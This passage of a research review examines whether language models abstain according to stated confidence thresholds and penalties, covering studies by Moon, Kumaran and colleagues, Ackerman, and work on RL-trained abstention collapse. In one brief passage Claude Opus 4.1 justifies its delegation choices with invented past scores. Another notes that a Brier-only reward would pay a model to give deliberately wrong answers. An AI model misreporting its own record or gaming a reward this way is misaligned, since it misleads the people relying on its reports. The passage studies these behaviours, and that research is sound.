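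Moon used one number to summarize how a model responds to the threshold. For c = 60, 70, 80 and 85, a model following the rule answers at t = 0.5 and abstains at t = 0.9, so its probability of giving the answer should fall from 1 to 0. For c = 20, 40 and 95, the right decision is the same at both thresholds, so the probability should not change. The number is the average fall in the first group minus the average fall in the second. It is 1 for a model that follows the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores the threshold.

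The 12 small versions averaged 0.037. A low score doesn't prove that a model ignores the threshold, because a model that switches gradually around the right point also scores low. Moon calculates a score of 0.22 for one gradual response and 0.05 for an even more gradual one. Moon therefore also estimated the stated probability at which each model became as likely to answer as to abstain. For OLMo 3, this point rose from 55% at t = 0.5 to 64% at t = 0.75 and 68% at t = 0.9, which was the right direction but not far enough. For Tulu 3, it fell from 11% to 5%, so a stricter rule made the model slightly more willing to answer.

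Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own estimate of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability, so for them the experiment doesn't isolate how they use the threshold. When Moon removed the question and answer and described only an unnamed quiz, the Tulu 3 versions scored between 0.30 and 0.51, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 when the question and answer were included. They could partly follow the rule in the abstract but hardly used it when given a real answer.

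Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did much better when given a real answer, scoring 0.46 and 0.31 on a smaller set of 20 questions. But when they had to answer questions themselves, raising the threshold hardly changed how often they abstained. Being able to compare a supplied probability with a threshold is evidently not enough for a model to apply the threshold to its own answers.

### Why the studies disagree

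Kalai and colleagues found that abstention rose with the threshold, Wang and colleagues found that it barely changed, and Moon found that it stayed flat or fell. The studies differ in several ways.

| | Kalai and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Four leading reasoning models | Ten, from small open models to Gemini 3 Flash | Open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters |
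| Questions | SimpleQA | HLE, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K | Mainly TriviaQA and PopQA |
| Rule in the prompt | Threshold and credit for abstaining | Penalty only | Threshold and credit for abstaining |
| Reply requested | Free text | Best answer with confidence, or "ABSTAIN" | Free text, or only an answer or "I abstain" |
| Abstention as the stakes rose | Increased | Nearly flat | Flat or slightly lower |

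Kalai and colleagues' results most likely differ from Moon's because the models differed. Moon used the same rule, so wording doesn't explain the difference, and the choice of questions probably doesn't either. When Moon gave the four released small models 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, none abstained detectably more at t = 0.9 than at 0.75. The leading models are much larger than the small ones and are also trained to reason at length, and either could be responsible. Moon also tested a reasoning version of OLMo 3, whose abstention rate rose by 3 points between the same thresholds, but with 100 questions the true change could have been anything from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 12.

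The disagreement between Kalai and colleagues and Wang and colleagues is harder to explain, since both tested recent commercial models. Stating a penalty instead of a threshold may matter less than it seems, because Kalai and colleagues got similar results when they tried penalties on a small scale. The other possible explanations are the request for a best answer, the request for a confidence figure, the harder questions and the particular models. Kumaran and colleagues, who stated thresholds directly, also found that large models abstained more as the threshold rose.

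Results for GPT-5-mini suggest that how often a model abstains depends heavily on the setting. It left 63% of SimpleQA questions unanswered when Kalai and colleagues stated no rule, but it was among the models that answered nearly everything in RiskEval. In Zong and colleagues' study, it abstained on 12% to 35% of PopQA questions across the payoffs in the table above. This last comparison is less certain because the study's appendix lists GPT-5.5's technical identifier beside the name GPT-5 mini.

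None of these studies tested leading and small models with the same set of wordings, so it is unclear whether leading models use the stated number or partly react, as smaller models do, to being told that they may abstain.

### What a test has to report

In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) proposes that leaderboards use the same replies to show each model's score at every threshold t. Any sensible set of points for right answers, errors and abstentions can be rescaled so that a right answer earns 1, an error 0 and an abstention t. Varying t from 0 to 1 therefore covers every penalty for an error, and t = 0 gives ordinary accuracy.

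Ravikumar applied this to the 2024 SimpleQA results for eight models. GPT-4o ranked second by accuracy but sixth at t = 0.5. OpenAI's o1-preview ranked first at t = 0.5 and fifth at t = 0.67. Always abstaining would have scored higher than all eight at both thresholds, because the best of them got 47% of its answers right.

These scores help users choose between models if they know how serious an error would be. But they come from one fixed set of replies, so they can't show whether a model would change when it abstains if the prompt stated the penalty for an error. A tester can check this by collecting new replies at each stated threshold and scoring every set at every penalty. If the model follows the stated thresholds, the replies it gave under a strict one should score best when the penalty is high.

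Zong and colleagues' figures allow a small version of this comparison. If a wrong answer loses 1 point and abstaining earns 0.8, the replies GPT-5 mini gave when offered 0.8 for abstaining would average 0.41 points per question. The replies it gave when offered only 0.2 would average 0.37 under the same scoring. The model adjusted in the right direction, but this raised its average by only 0.04 points, to about half of the 0.8 it would have earned by always abstaining.

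Even then, models that behave very differently can get similar scores. At t = 0.9, OLMo 3 scored −1.17 on Moon's SimpleQA Verified questions, close to Grok 4's −1.19 on the full SimpleQA set. But OLMo 3 abstained on 86% of its questions, and at t = 0.75 all 24 of its answers were wrong.

Moon therefore recommends reporting how often a model abstains, how its decisions respond to t, and which questions it answers. An invented example shows why a tester needs all three. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 50 questions, a 70% chance on each of another 30, and a 30% chance on each of the remaining 20. The table gives the expected results of four policies.

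| Policy | Answered at t = 0.5 | Answered at t = 0.9 | Right, of those answered at t = 0.9 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the threshold | 80 | 50 | 95% | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Withholds more as t rises, but at random | 80 | 50 | 75% | 0.39 | −0.78 |
| Always answers the best 80 | 80 | 80 | 86% | 0.57 | −0.35 |
| Answers only 10 of the easiest | 10 | 10 | 95% | 0.09 | 0.05 |

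The random policy abstains at the same rates as the policy that follows the threshold, so only the accuracy of its answers distinguishes it. The policy that always answers the best 80 questions appears to follow the threshold perfectly at t = 0.5, so a test at that threshold alone would miss its failure to adjust. The most cautious policy also fails to adjust, answering the same ten questions whatever the penalty. It still scores above zero at both penalties, and its answers at t = 0.9 are as accurate as those of the policy that follows the threshold.

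To judge how well the model chose which questions to answer, evaluators also need to make it answer the ones it declined. They also need to compare its choices with a selection based on a confidence signal, with the same share of questions answered in both cases.

The report should also include the wording of the prompt, because a single line changed Moon's average abstention rate by 71 points, far more than any change in the threshold did. Running each threshold with and without a line that mentions abstention, and running that line with no threshold, would show how much of the abstention comes from permission to abstain and how much from the stated cost of an error.

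## Whether the model acts on its own confidence

A model that abstains on the right questions may be responding to a signal of its own uncertainty, or it may have learned that certain kinds of question, such as those about minor award winners, are usually hard. Both would lead to the same decision on most questions, but not when the model knows the answer to a question that looks hard or has learned a wrong answer to one that looks easy. A model that goes by apparent difficulty would withhold the correct answer in the first case and give the wrong answer in the second.

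Moon found that a model trained to abstain had mostly learned which questions are generally difficult. Models without such training may behave differently, and several studies have investigated what their abstentions depend on.

### Confidence measured before abstention is possible

Kumaran and colleagues ran the most detailed of these studies, in four phases, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on SimpleQA. In the first phase, GPT-4o had no option to abstain and got 63.7% right, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each answer.

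They measured confidence at this stage because a model's probabilities can change once it has the option to abstain. In a later phase, the prompt allowed abstention and stated a threshold, and the confidence measured there already reflected that instruction. A correlation between that confidence and abstention would have shown little more than that both reflected the same decision.

In the second phase, GPT-4o could abstain by choosing option 5, and it did so on 56.6% of questions. Kumaran and colleagues then tested how well four measures predicted whether it would abstain. The table shows the pseudo-R² for each measure alone, which is 0 if the measure doesn't help and approaches 1 as the predictions become perfect.

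| Measure | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase | 0.106 |
| Difficulty of the question | 0.019 |
| Topic and wording | 0.017 |
| How closely Wikipedia text matched the question | 0.005 |

Confidence was by far the best predictor of whether GPT-4o abstained. A 10-percentage-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. But 0.106 is low, so most of the variation in GPT-4o's abstentions remained unexplained.

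The comparison is also less conclusive than it looks, because GPT-4o could have used cues that none of the measures captured. The difficulty score was GPT-4o's own accuracy over 20 runs with the options in different orders, so it measured difficulty for GPT-4o rather than for models in general. The measure of topic and wording kept only 23% of the variation in a numerical summary of each question, and the Wikipedia search found nothing for 32% of the questions.

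The other three models provide a better test, because GPT-4o's accuracy is an outside measure of difficulty for them. Difficulty alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.017 for DeepSeek's abstentions, and adding DeepSeek's confidence raised it to 0.139. For Gemma 3 27B, the increase was from 0.026 to 0.084. In both cases, the model's confidence helped predict when it abstained, even after accounting for difficulty as measured by GPT-4o's accuracy.

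### What the abstentions achieved

Acting on confidence helps only if it separates right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o withheld more than half of its answers, yet its accuracy on the questions it answered was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong replies. The final column assumes that allowing abstention didn't change what the model would have answered.

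| Model | Right, when forced to answer | Abstained, when allowed | Right, of those answered | Right, of those withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 57% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 82% | 77% | 66% |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 44% | 71% | 59% |

By this estimate, at least half of the answers each model withheld would have been right. All four models did only slightly better than they would have by withholding answers at random.

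GPT-4o could have got a larger share of its answers right by using its token probabilities to decide which ones to give. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for these probabilities. If the confidence in right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, about 94% of the most confident 43% of answers would be right. The true figure may be lower, because *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.80 for GPT-4o and three other models. But even an AUROC of 0.62 would make about 73% of them right, still more than the 69% GPT-4o achieved.

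The prompt may be partly responsible, because it wrongly warned that some questions might have no correct option. A model could therefore have chosen 5 to mean "none of these is right" instead of "I don't know". Low confidence in the best option would make either meaning more likely, so the correlation with confidence doesn't show which one the model meant.

### Changing the signal inside the model

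A correlation can't show that confidence causes abstention, so in the third phase Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma's internal activity. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a network's activations while it processes a prompt. To find the pattern, they took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. It had strongly favoured its answer over abstaining on 25 of them and only slightly favoured it on the other 25. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other.

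They then added or subtracted this pattern while Gemma answered 500 other questions. Without this steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of them. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised the rate to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the answered questions changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%. So steering greatly changed how often Gemma abstained but had only a small effect on whether it abstained on the right questions.

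Steering could have worked by changing Gemma's confidence or by changing the rule that turns confidence into a decision. Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much each contributed. For confidence, they multiplied steering's effect on confidence by confidence's effect on abstention with other influences held constant. One unit of steering raised the confidence measure by 0.11, and a one-unit rise in that measure lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. With unrounded figures, the product is −0.55, which is 67% of the total effect of −0.82. By the same method, a change in the rule accounted for 26%.

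The 67% is weaker evidence than it seems because the measure of confidence is close to being the decision it is supposed to explain. The measure was the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of abstaining. Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than the best answer.

The steering pattern has a similar problem, because the researchers also chose the 50 questions by comparing the best answer with abstaining. The average probability of abstaining was 0.12 in one group and 0.27 in the other. The experiment shows that Gemma has an internal pattern that controls abstention, but the pattern may represent Gemma's inclination to answer rather than its chance of being right.

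### Telling the model where to put the cut-off

In the fourth phase, the prompt told each model to estimate silently how likely its answer was to be right, then to abstain if the estimate was below a stated threshold. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Kumaran and colleagues fitted the equation

log-odds of abstaining = b₀ + b_T × T − b_C × C,

where T is the stated threshold and C is the confidence from the first phase, both in percent. They also included the difficulty of the question. The coefficient b_T measures how strongly the model responds to the threshold, and b_C how strongly it responds to its confidence. A model that follows the instruction should give T and C equal weight and be equally likely to answer or abstain when they are equal.

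GPT-4o responded to both its confidence and the threshold. Adding confidence to an equation that predicted abstention from the threshold alone raised the pseudo-R² from 0.11 to 0.24. But the model gave confidence 1.8 times as much weight as the threshold, and it abstained too readily. When it was 80% confident, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only 46%. According to Moon's summary, it abstained on 47% of the questions even when the threshold was 10%.

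The prompt may explain part of this caution. Choosing 5 now meant asking an "oracle LLM" for advice, and the prompt had described an oracle as a model that knows all the correct answers and stated no penalty for asking. A model trying to answer correctly, rather than to follow the threshold exactly, would have had good reason to ask every time.

With the first version of the prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. Kumaran and colleagues then had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that led Gemma to abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. Thirteen of the paraphrases produced abstention rates above 80% at that threshold, so high abstention was not unique to the chosen one. But choosing the prompt by its abstention rate made a strong response to the threshold more likely.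 The result shows that Gemma can respond to a threshold under a suitable prompt, but it doesn't show that Gemma usually does.

The researchers excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it rarely abstained, so their conclusion that confidence guides abstention in every model they analysed applies only to models that abstained often enough to study.

### Confidence or readiness to commit

Kumaran and colleagues found that the confidence models stated in words was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet it still helped to predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. This is odd because, if models abstain when they detect probable errors, a poor indicator of errors shouldn't add much to the prediction.

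Kumaran's follow-up tested this with a different procedure. A model first answered a question and stated its confidence, without being told about abstention. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to an imaginary user or replace it with "I don't know". Kumaran calculated two AUROCs for each confidence signal, one for predicting whether the answer was right and one for predicting whether the model would show it.

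For four models on two sets of questions, confidence stated in words predicted whether the model would commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with a median difference of 0.13. For token probabilities, the median difference was 0.02. Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with token probabilities. The remainder barely predicted whether an answer was correct, but it still predicted whether the model would commit to it. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern on questions that included some from Humanity's Last Exam.

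So stated confidence seems to partly measure how ready the model is to commit to an answer. In two Gemma models, this readiness was already detectable in the internal activity just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining. Steering one of the models along a direction associated with stated confidence changed how often it abstained. This direction came from the stage before abstention was mentioned, which avoids one problem with the earlier steering experiment.

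These results support the idea that models act on an internal state, but weaken the idea that this state is an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. The models did abstain more often after wrong answers than after right ones in every case, by 3 to 22 percentage points. A tester who finds that a model abstains when its stated confidence is low should separately check whether low confidence goes with errors.

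### The Delegate Game

Another approach tests models without asking how confident they are. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) adapted tests that psychologists use with animals, which can't report how sure they are but can decline a difficult trial. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on 50 questions. It then gets similar questions and either answers each one or passes it to the teammate. The aim is for the two of them to get as many right as possible.

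Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions without a teammate. A model that uses its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it got wrong in that test. But it could also do this by delegating questions that look hard, so Ackerman used partial correlation, which removes the influence of a third quantity. If x is the decision to answer, y is whether the model got the question right before, and z is how easy the question looks, then

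r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)].

Suppose the decision to answer has a correlation of 0.4 with being right and 0.5 with the question looking easy, and being right has a correlation of 0.6 with the question looking easy. The partial correlation between answering and being right, controlling for how easy the question looks, is 0.14, so apparent easiness accounts for most of the original 0.4.

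The real analysis controlled for several features at once, including topic, question length and, for one set, people's ratings of each question's difficulty. Across 17 models and four question sets, the highest partial correlation was 0.3. Many models had a correlation reliably above zero, but few did on all four sets. Newer models generally did better.

Whether a model answered correctly in the earlier test is a rough measure of its uncertainty, since it can guess correctly by luck. Ackerman therefore repeated the analysis using the spread of the model's token probabilities over the answer options, which raised the highest correlation to nearly 0.5. For these models, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right.

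The surface features were often at least as closely related to the decisions as the models' own uncertainty was. Nearly 30% of the features that reliably predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction, with models delegating more where they were more accurate or less where they were less accurate. For example, several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on those.

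A model that used its uncertainty well when deciding whether to delegate to its teammate would have let the pair get more questions right than its better member could alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved this, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another. OpenAI's models were nearly always too reluctant to delegate. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its choices with invented past results. It gave its earlier score as 22% in one reply and 64% in others, although it had not been shown a score.

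A model in this game might start producing an answer and delegate only when no option stands out, without directly assessing its uncertainty. Ackerman tested this with a version in which the model first chose only whether to answer or delegate, and saw the question again if it chose to answer. The relationship between delegation and uncertainty weakened but generally remained.

### The Second Chance Game

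Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test, is told that its previous answer was wrong, and has to give a different one. The prompt doesn't show the previous answer, so to succeed the model has to work out what it would normally say and then avoid it.

Models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, so Ackerman also ran a version in which the prompt claimed that the previous answer had been lost. The score is

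(change rate in the game − change rate when "lost") / (1 − change rate when "lost").

A model that changes 60% of its answers in the game, and 20% when told its answers were lost, scores 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5, and most scored lower.

GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 were the only models whose results on both multiple-choice sets couldn't be explained by simpler strategies, such as choosing at random or picking an implausible option. Other models did best in the Delegate Game. Judging how uncertain an answer is and anticipating the answer therefore seem to be separate abilities, and success at anticipating answers is little evidence that a model will abstain when it should.

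### Whether the signal is about the model itself

A model's confidence could also reflect general knowledge about which questions are difficult. If so, a different model should predict its errors equally well. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether their own answers and each other's were right. When the models could see the answers, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. In another comparison, the two were about equally good at predicting the correctness of either model. Neither result suggests that a model has much information about its own errors that other models lack.

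*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) similarly argues that cues in the questions inflate the results of many tests of self-awareness. Both papers study predictions of errors, not decisions to abstain. A model could base its decisions to abstain on an internal signal even if an outsider could estimate that signal from the question and answer.

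A more direct test is to compare a model's decisions about which problems to attempt with both its own success rate and another model's. Yang and colleagues did this for 722 programming problems, sampling 32 solutions to each problem from each model. If a model's decisions follow its own success rate after controlling for the other model's, general difficulty can't fully explain them. But before any training in self-assessment, the two Qwen models they used chose to attempt every problem, so there was no variation in their decisions to explain.

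Moon's results suggest that small open models use only some of the available information when deciding whether to abstain. For every 100 questions on which the models abstained, they withheld about 7 more right answers than selection by P(True) would have. They did about as well as selection by P(IK). Both comparisons depended on the grading method, so they are only weak evidence about what the models relied on.

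### Asking for help at a certain loss

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a model can respond to its confidence and still make bad decisions. The researchers gave seven open models 2,291 multiple-choice questions and let them either answer or consult an expert. A right answer earned 1 point, whether it came from the model or the expert, and a wrong one earned 0. The prompt stated the expert's accuracy and two penalties for consulting, one fixed and one for waiting, in 54 combinations.

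A model trying to maximize its score should consult the expert when

its confidence < expert accuracy − fee − waiting cost.

If the expert is right 80% of the time, with no fee and a waiting penalty of 0.1 points, the model should consult when its confidence is below 70%. At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, it should never consult, because even a right answer from the expert would lose it half a point, while a wrong answer of its own would lose nothing.

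At that cost, the models still consulted the expert on between 21% and 94% of questions. Consulting was the worse choice whatever the answers were, so this result doesn't depend on how well anyone measured the models' confidence. In another test of 46 models, including commercial ones, 16 consulted the expert on clearly more than half of the questions at the highest cost.

But all seven models asked for help more often when they were less confident. When waiting was free, the models consulted the expert on 38% to 98% of the questions they were least confident about (the bottom tenth) and on 0% to 52% of those they were most confident about. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for the costs and the expert's accuracy.

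The expert's stated accuracy barely affected how often the models asked for help. When asking carried no penalty, raising that accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 6. Adding a 0.1-point penalty for waiting made four of the models ask more often, by 12 to 14 percentage points. Merely telling the models that the expert would reply after 0 seconds also made five of them ask more often.

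The models could read and compare the numbers, but they had trouble combining them. All seven picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. Given their own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the cost, they chose the better action only 59% to 69% of the time. Always choosing the same action would have scored 50%. When the prompt gave the expected score of each action, the models chose correctly 83% to 99.7% of the time.

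The models had at most 32 billion parameters and ran with extended reasoning turned off, though it might have helped with the arithmetic. The researchers also selected only models that asked for help on 5% to 95% of questions when asking was free, so the sample excludes models that always or never ask.

In a separate task, the researchers applied the scoring rule from outside the model, with Qwen3-32B as the expert. This earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. But a rule that used only each model's overall accuracy, ignoring its confidence in individual answers, did just as well, so the improvement came from weighing the points at stake correctly and not from the confidence scores.

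### A signal that is too weak to change the reply

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts inside models that decide between answering and abstaining. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using answerable and unanswerable questions from three datasets. Just before a model wrote its first word, they measured its commit-abstain margin, which is its score for the most likely word to begin an answer minus its score for the most likely word to begin an abstention. A positive margin means that the model is about to answer, and this prediction matched what it did in 97.6% of cases.

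The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81. But it was positive, favoring an answer, on 27% of the unanswerable questions. The models contained some information that these questions were unanswerable, but it had too little effect on the decision.

To find which parts of the network were responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to make the margin larger on answerable questions and smaller on unanswerable ones. They then applied pressure to open or close all the gates. The components whose gates resisted this pressure, about 5% of each network, mattered to the decision to answer or abstain. Those that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers, and those that promoted abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the decision.

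Strengthening the abstention components up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20% but increased abstentions on answerable questions from 32% to 42%. Strengthening the other components had the opposite effect. Both changes reduced one kind of error and increased the other, as moving a cut-off does.

The components contained more information than the models used. A small classifier trained on their activity made the correct decision about whether to answer in 81% of cases, compared with 69% for the models' own margins. It also reduced unnecessary abstentions from 32% to 13%. A classifier trained on the same number of other, randomly chosen components did no better than the models themselves.

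Nguyen and colleagues note that they studied only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to answerable ones. A signal that a passage lacks a necessary fact may come from reading the passage, regardless of how much the model knows. The circuit helps explain why a model invents an answer when none exists, but it may not explain why DeepSeek-V3 invented three birthdays for a real person.

### Responsive confidence and a cut-off that stays put

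These results are compatible with the finding, supported by both the RiskEval test and Moon's experiments, that stated penalties often don't affect abstention. A model can respond to its confidence without responding to the penalty for an error. In the equation that Kumaran and colleagues fitted, such a model has a large b_C and a b_T close to zero. It abstains more on answers it is less sure of, to the same extent at every stated threshold. The models that kept paying for help behaved much like this, since their requests depended on their confidence and hardly at all on the costs.

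The cut-off seems to depend on the model. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested models on five kinds of decision that people had made in practice, such as approving loans and moderating content. A model could make each decision itself or escalate it. The implied cut-offs differed greatly between models, and neither model type nor size predicted them. Stating the costs in the prompt helped mainly with reasoning models.

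In Kumaran and colleagues' second phase, the prompt stated no threshold, and the models' cut-offs differed widely. Gemma was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 38%, and DeepSeek at about 74%. By the formula L = t / (1 − t), Gemma's cut-off would suit a penalty of about 0.6 points for a wrong answer, and DeepSeek's a penalty of about 2.9. With the same cut-offs, both models would answer too often if the penalty were 9 points.

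A completely fixed cut-off doesn't explain all the results, though. GPT-4o abstained more as the stated threshold rose, and so did Gemma with a suitable prompt. Some of Moon's models abstained on a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which couldn't happen if both the cut-off and the confidence were fixed. Small changes in wording also changed how often models abstained or asked for help. For many models, the cut-off appears to depend more on the model and the wording of the prompt than on the stated penalty for a wrong answer.

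## When abstention has been trained into the model

If a model's confidence cut-off for answering depends more on the prompt than on how serious an error would be, a developer can try to train a better cut-off. Training also changes how test results should be interpreted, because a model trained to abstain on short trivia questions may do well on a trivia test without being any more likely to withhold doubtful answers on other tasks.

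### Labels and rewards

The older method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. R-Tuning, from 2024, builds its examples from the model's own failures. Zhang and colleagues describe the general procedure, which comes down to three steps:

1. Ask the model training questions with known answers.
2. Label the questions it can't answer "I don't know", and keep the answers to the rest.
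3. Fine-tune the model on these examples.

The abstention labels fit only the version of the model that produced them. If the model later learns to answer a question correctly, training it on the old label teaches it to withhold that answer.

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels by grading the replies the model gives during training. TruthRL gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. The model usually writes several replies to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If six of eight replies are wrong and two are abstentions, the average reward is −0.75. The abstentions score above that, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on that question.

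### An answer rate that hardly moves

With TruthRL's rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. Changing the reward for abstaining should change that threshold and therefore the share of questions the model answers. The table shows the coverage of the three versions of TruthRL that Zhang and colleagues compared, averaged over three models and three question sets.

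| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 55% |
| 0 | 50% | 56% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 55% |

Coverage varied from 19% to 92% across models and question sets, but it changed little with the reward for abstaining. On PopQA, Llama 3.1 8B even answered more questions as the reward rose (38%, 43% and 46%).

Terven and colleagues put the threshold in the prompt as well as in the reward. They trained Qwen3-14B at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, then tested it at 0.65 and 0.85. On TriviaQA, training cut average coverage from 79% to 28% and risk from 43% to 22%. But raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points in a control whose reward ignored the stated threshold. Training made the model more cautious, but there was no sign that the threshold-dependent reward taught it to use the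 threshold.

The comparison of replies within each group may be partly responsible. In this study, a right answer scored 1 − t and a wrong one scored −t, which gives 0.4 and −0.6 at t = 0.6, and 0.1 and −0.9 at t = 0.9. The difference is always 1 point, so if every sampled reply in a group is an answer, the training signal is the same at every threshold t. The model can learn how heavily errors are penalized only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

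### How a penalty can silence a model

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) proved that penalizing errors during training can drive the answer rate almost to zero, even on questions the model can answer. They assume that answering every question loses points on average, that the model chooses between answering and abstaining during training, and that its decisions on different questions share some parameters.

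Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, and a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the training questions and a 20% chance on the other half. It should answer the easy half, where it gains an average of 0.6 points per question, and abstain on the hard half, where answering loses an average of 2.2. Answering everything loses 0.8 points per question on average, so training lowers the model's general inclination to answer, even on the easy questions.

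Developers usually add a term, called a KL penalty, that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. Che and colleagues showed why it fails here. Let v be the model's inclination to answer, v₀ its original value and σ(v) the probability of answering. For a single question, training changes v in proportion to

σ(v)[1 − σ(v)] × [m − β(v − v₀)],

where m is the average score from answering and β is the strength of the pull. The first factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 tries. It multiplies both the reward and the pull back, so both fade as the model stops answering. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, and the training curve looks like progress.

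One experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions. On a separate set of 500 easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from about 100% to under 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model still got 94–97% of them right. In a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%. In a 7-billion-parameter version, the probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps and stayed low for about 6,000 more before the model began to answer again.

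Their analysis also shows that training may not apply the penalty for wrong answers that the developer chose. A common method, GRPO, divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. If a group has one answer and seven abstentions, a right answer then counts as +2.65 and a wrong one as −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. Once the model rarely answers, training pushes it towards a confidence threshold of 50%, even if the developer wanted 90%.

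Che and colleagues built their training mixtures so that answering everything would lose points, and they made the model use its first token to choose between answering and abstaining. They didn't test abstentions in free text. Their proof also doesn't directly explain why TruthRL's coverage stayed near 55%. With TruthRL's penalty of only 1 point, answering everything in the example mixture above would gain 0.1 points per question, so the first condition would fail.

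### Training the confidence instead

A developer can avoid this collapse by making the model answer every training question and state its confidence, then withholding the low-confidence answers. According to Che and colleagues, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, rewarding the model for both correctness and a good Brier score on its stated confidence.

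The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%. A model that honestly reports a 30% chance of being right also gets an average penalty of 0.21. If it were judged only by its Brier score, it could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Che and colleagues proved that giving correctness more weight than the Brier score removes the incentive to do this.

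When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B this way, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% on questions it could usually answer. But they read its confidence from its internal activations, so the result doesn't show that training the stated percentage would work as well. Moon trained models to state their confidence themselves. OLMo 3 gave nearly the same figure for every answer in two of three runs, but Qwen2.5-7B learned to vary its confidence. With a 3-point penalty, it scored 0.07 by answering only when its stated confidence was above 75%, while the untrained model scored −0.05 when it decided for itself whether to answer.

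### Trained at two thresholds, tested at others

Moon also trained OLMo 3 7B to decide when to abstain, using 2,276 TriviaQA questions. For each question, Moon used the model's recalibrated P(True) to estimate the chance that its answer was right. Each question appeared in four prompts. One prompt stated no rule and another told the model never to abstain, and Moon trained the model to give its answer in both cases. The other two prompts stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and Moon trained the model to answer if the estimate was above the threshold and otherwise to say "I don't know".

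Moon later trained another version at four thresholds. The table shows the coverage of both versions on 1,000 test questions. The last column shows the coverage from applying the training rule directly, which means answering only when the estimate is above the threshold.

| Threshold t | Trained at 0.5 and 0.9 | Trained at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | Training rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% | 68% |
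| 0.4 | Not tested | 54% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The version trained at two thresholds answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, although 0.3 is more lenient. At 0.75 it did no better than always abstaining. Training at 0.9, one of its two thresholds, may have taught it little except to abstain, because the target was an answer for only 3.3% of the questions.

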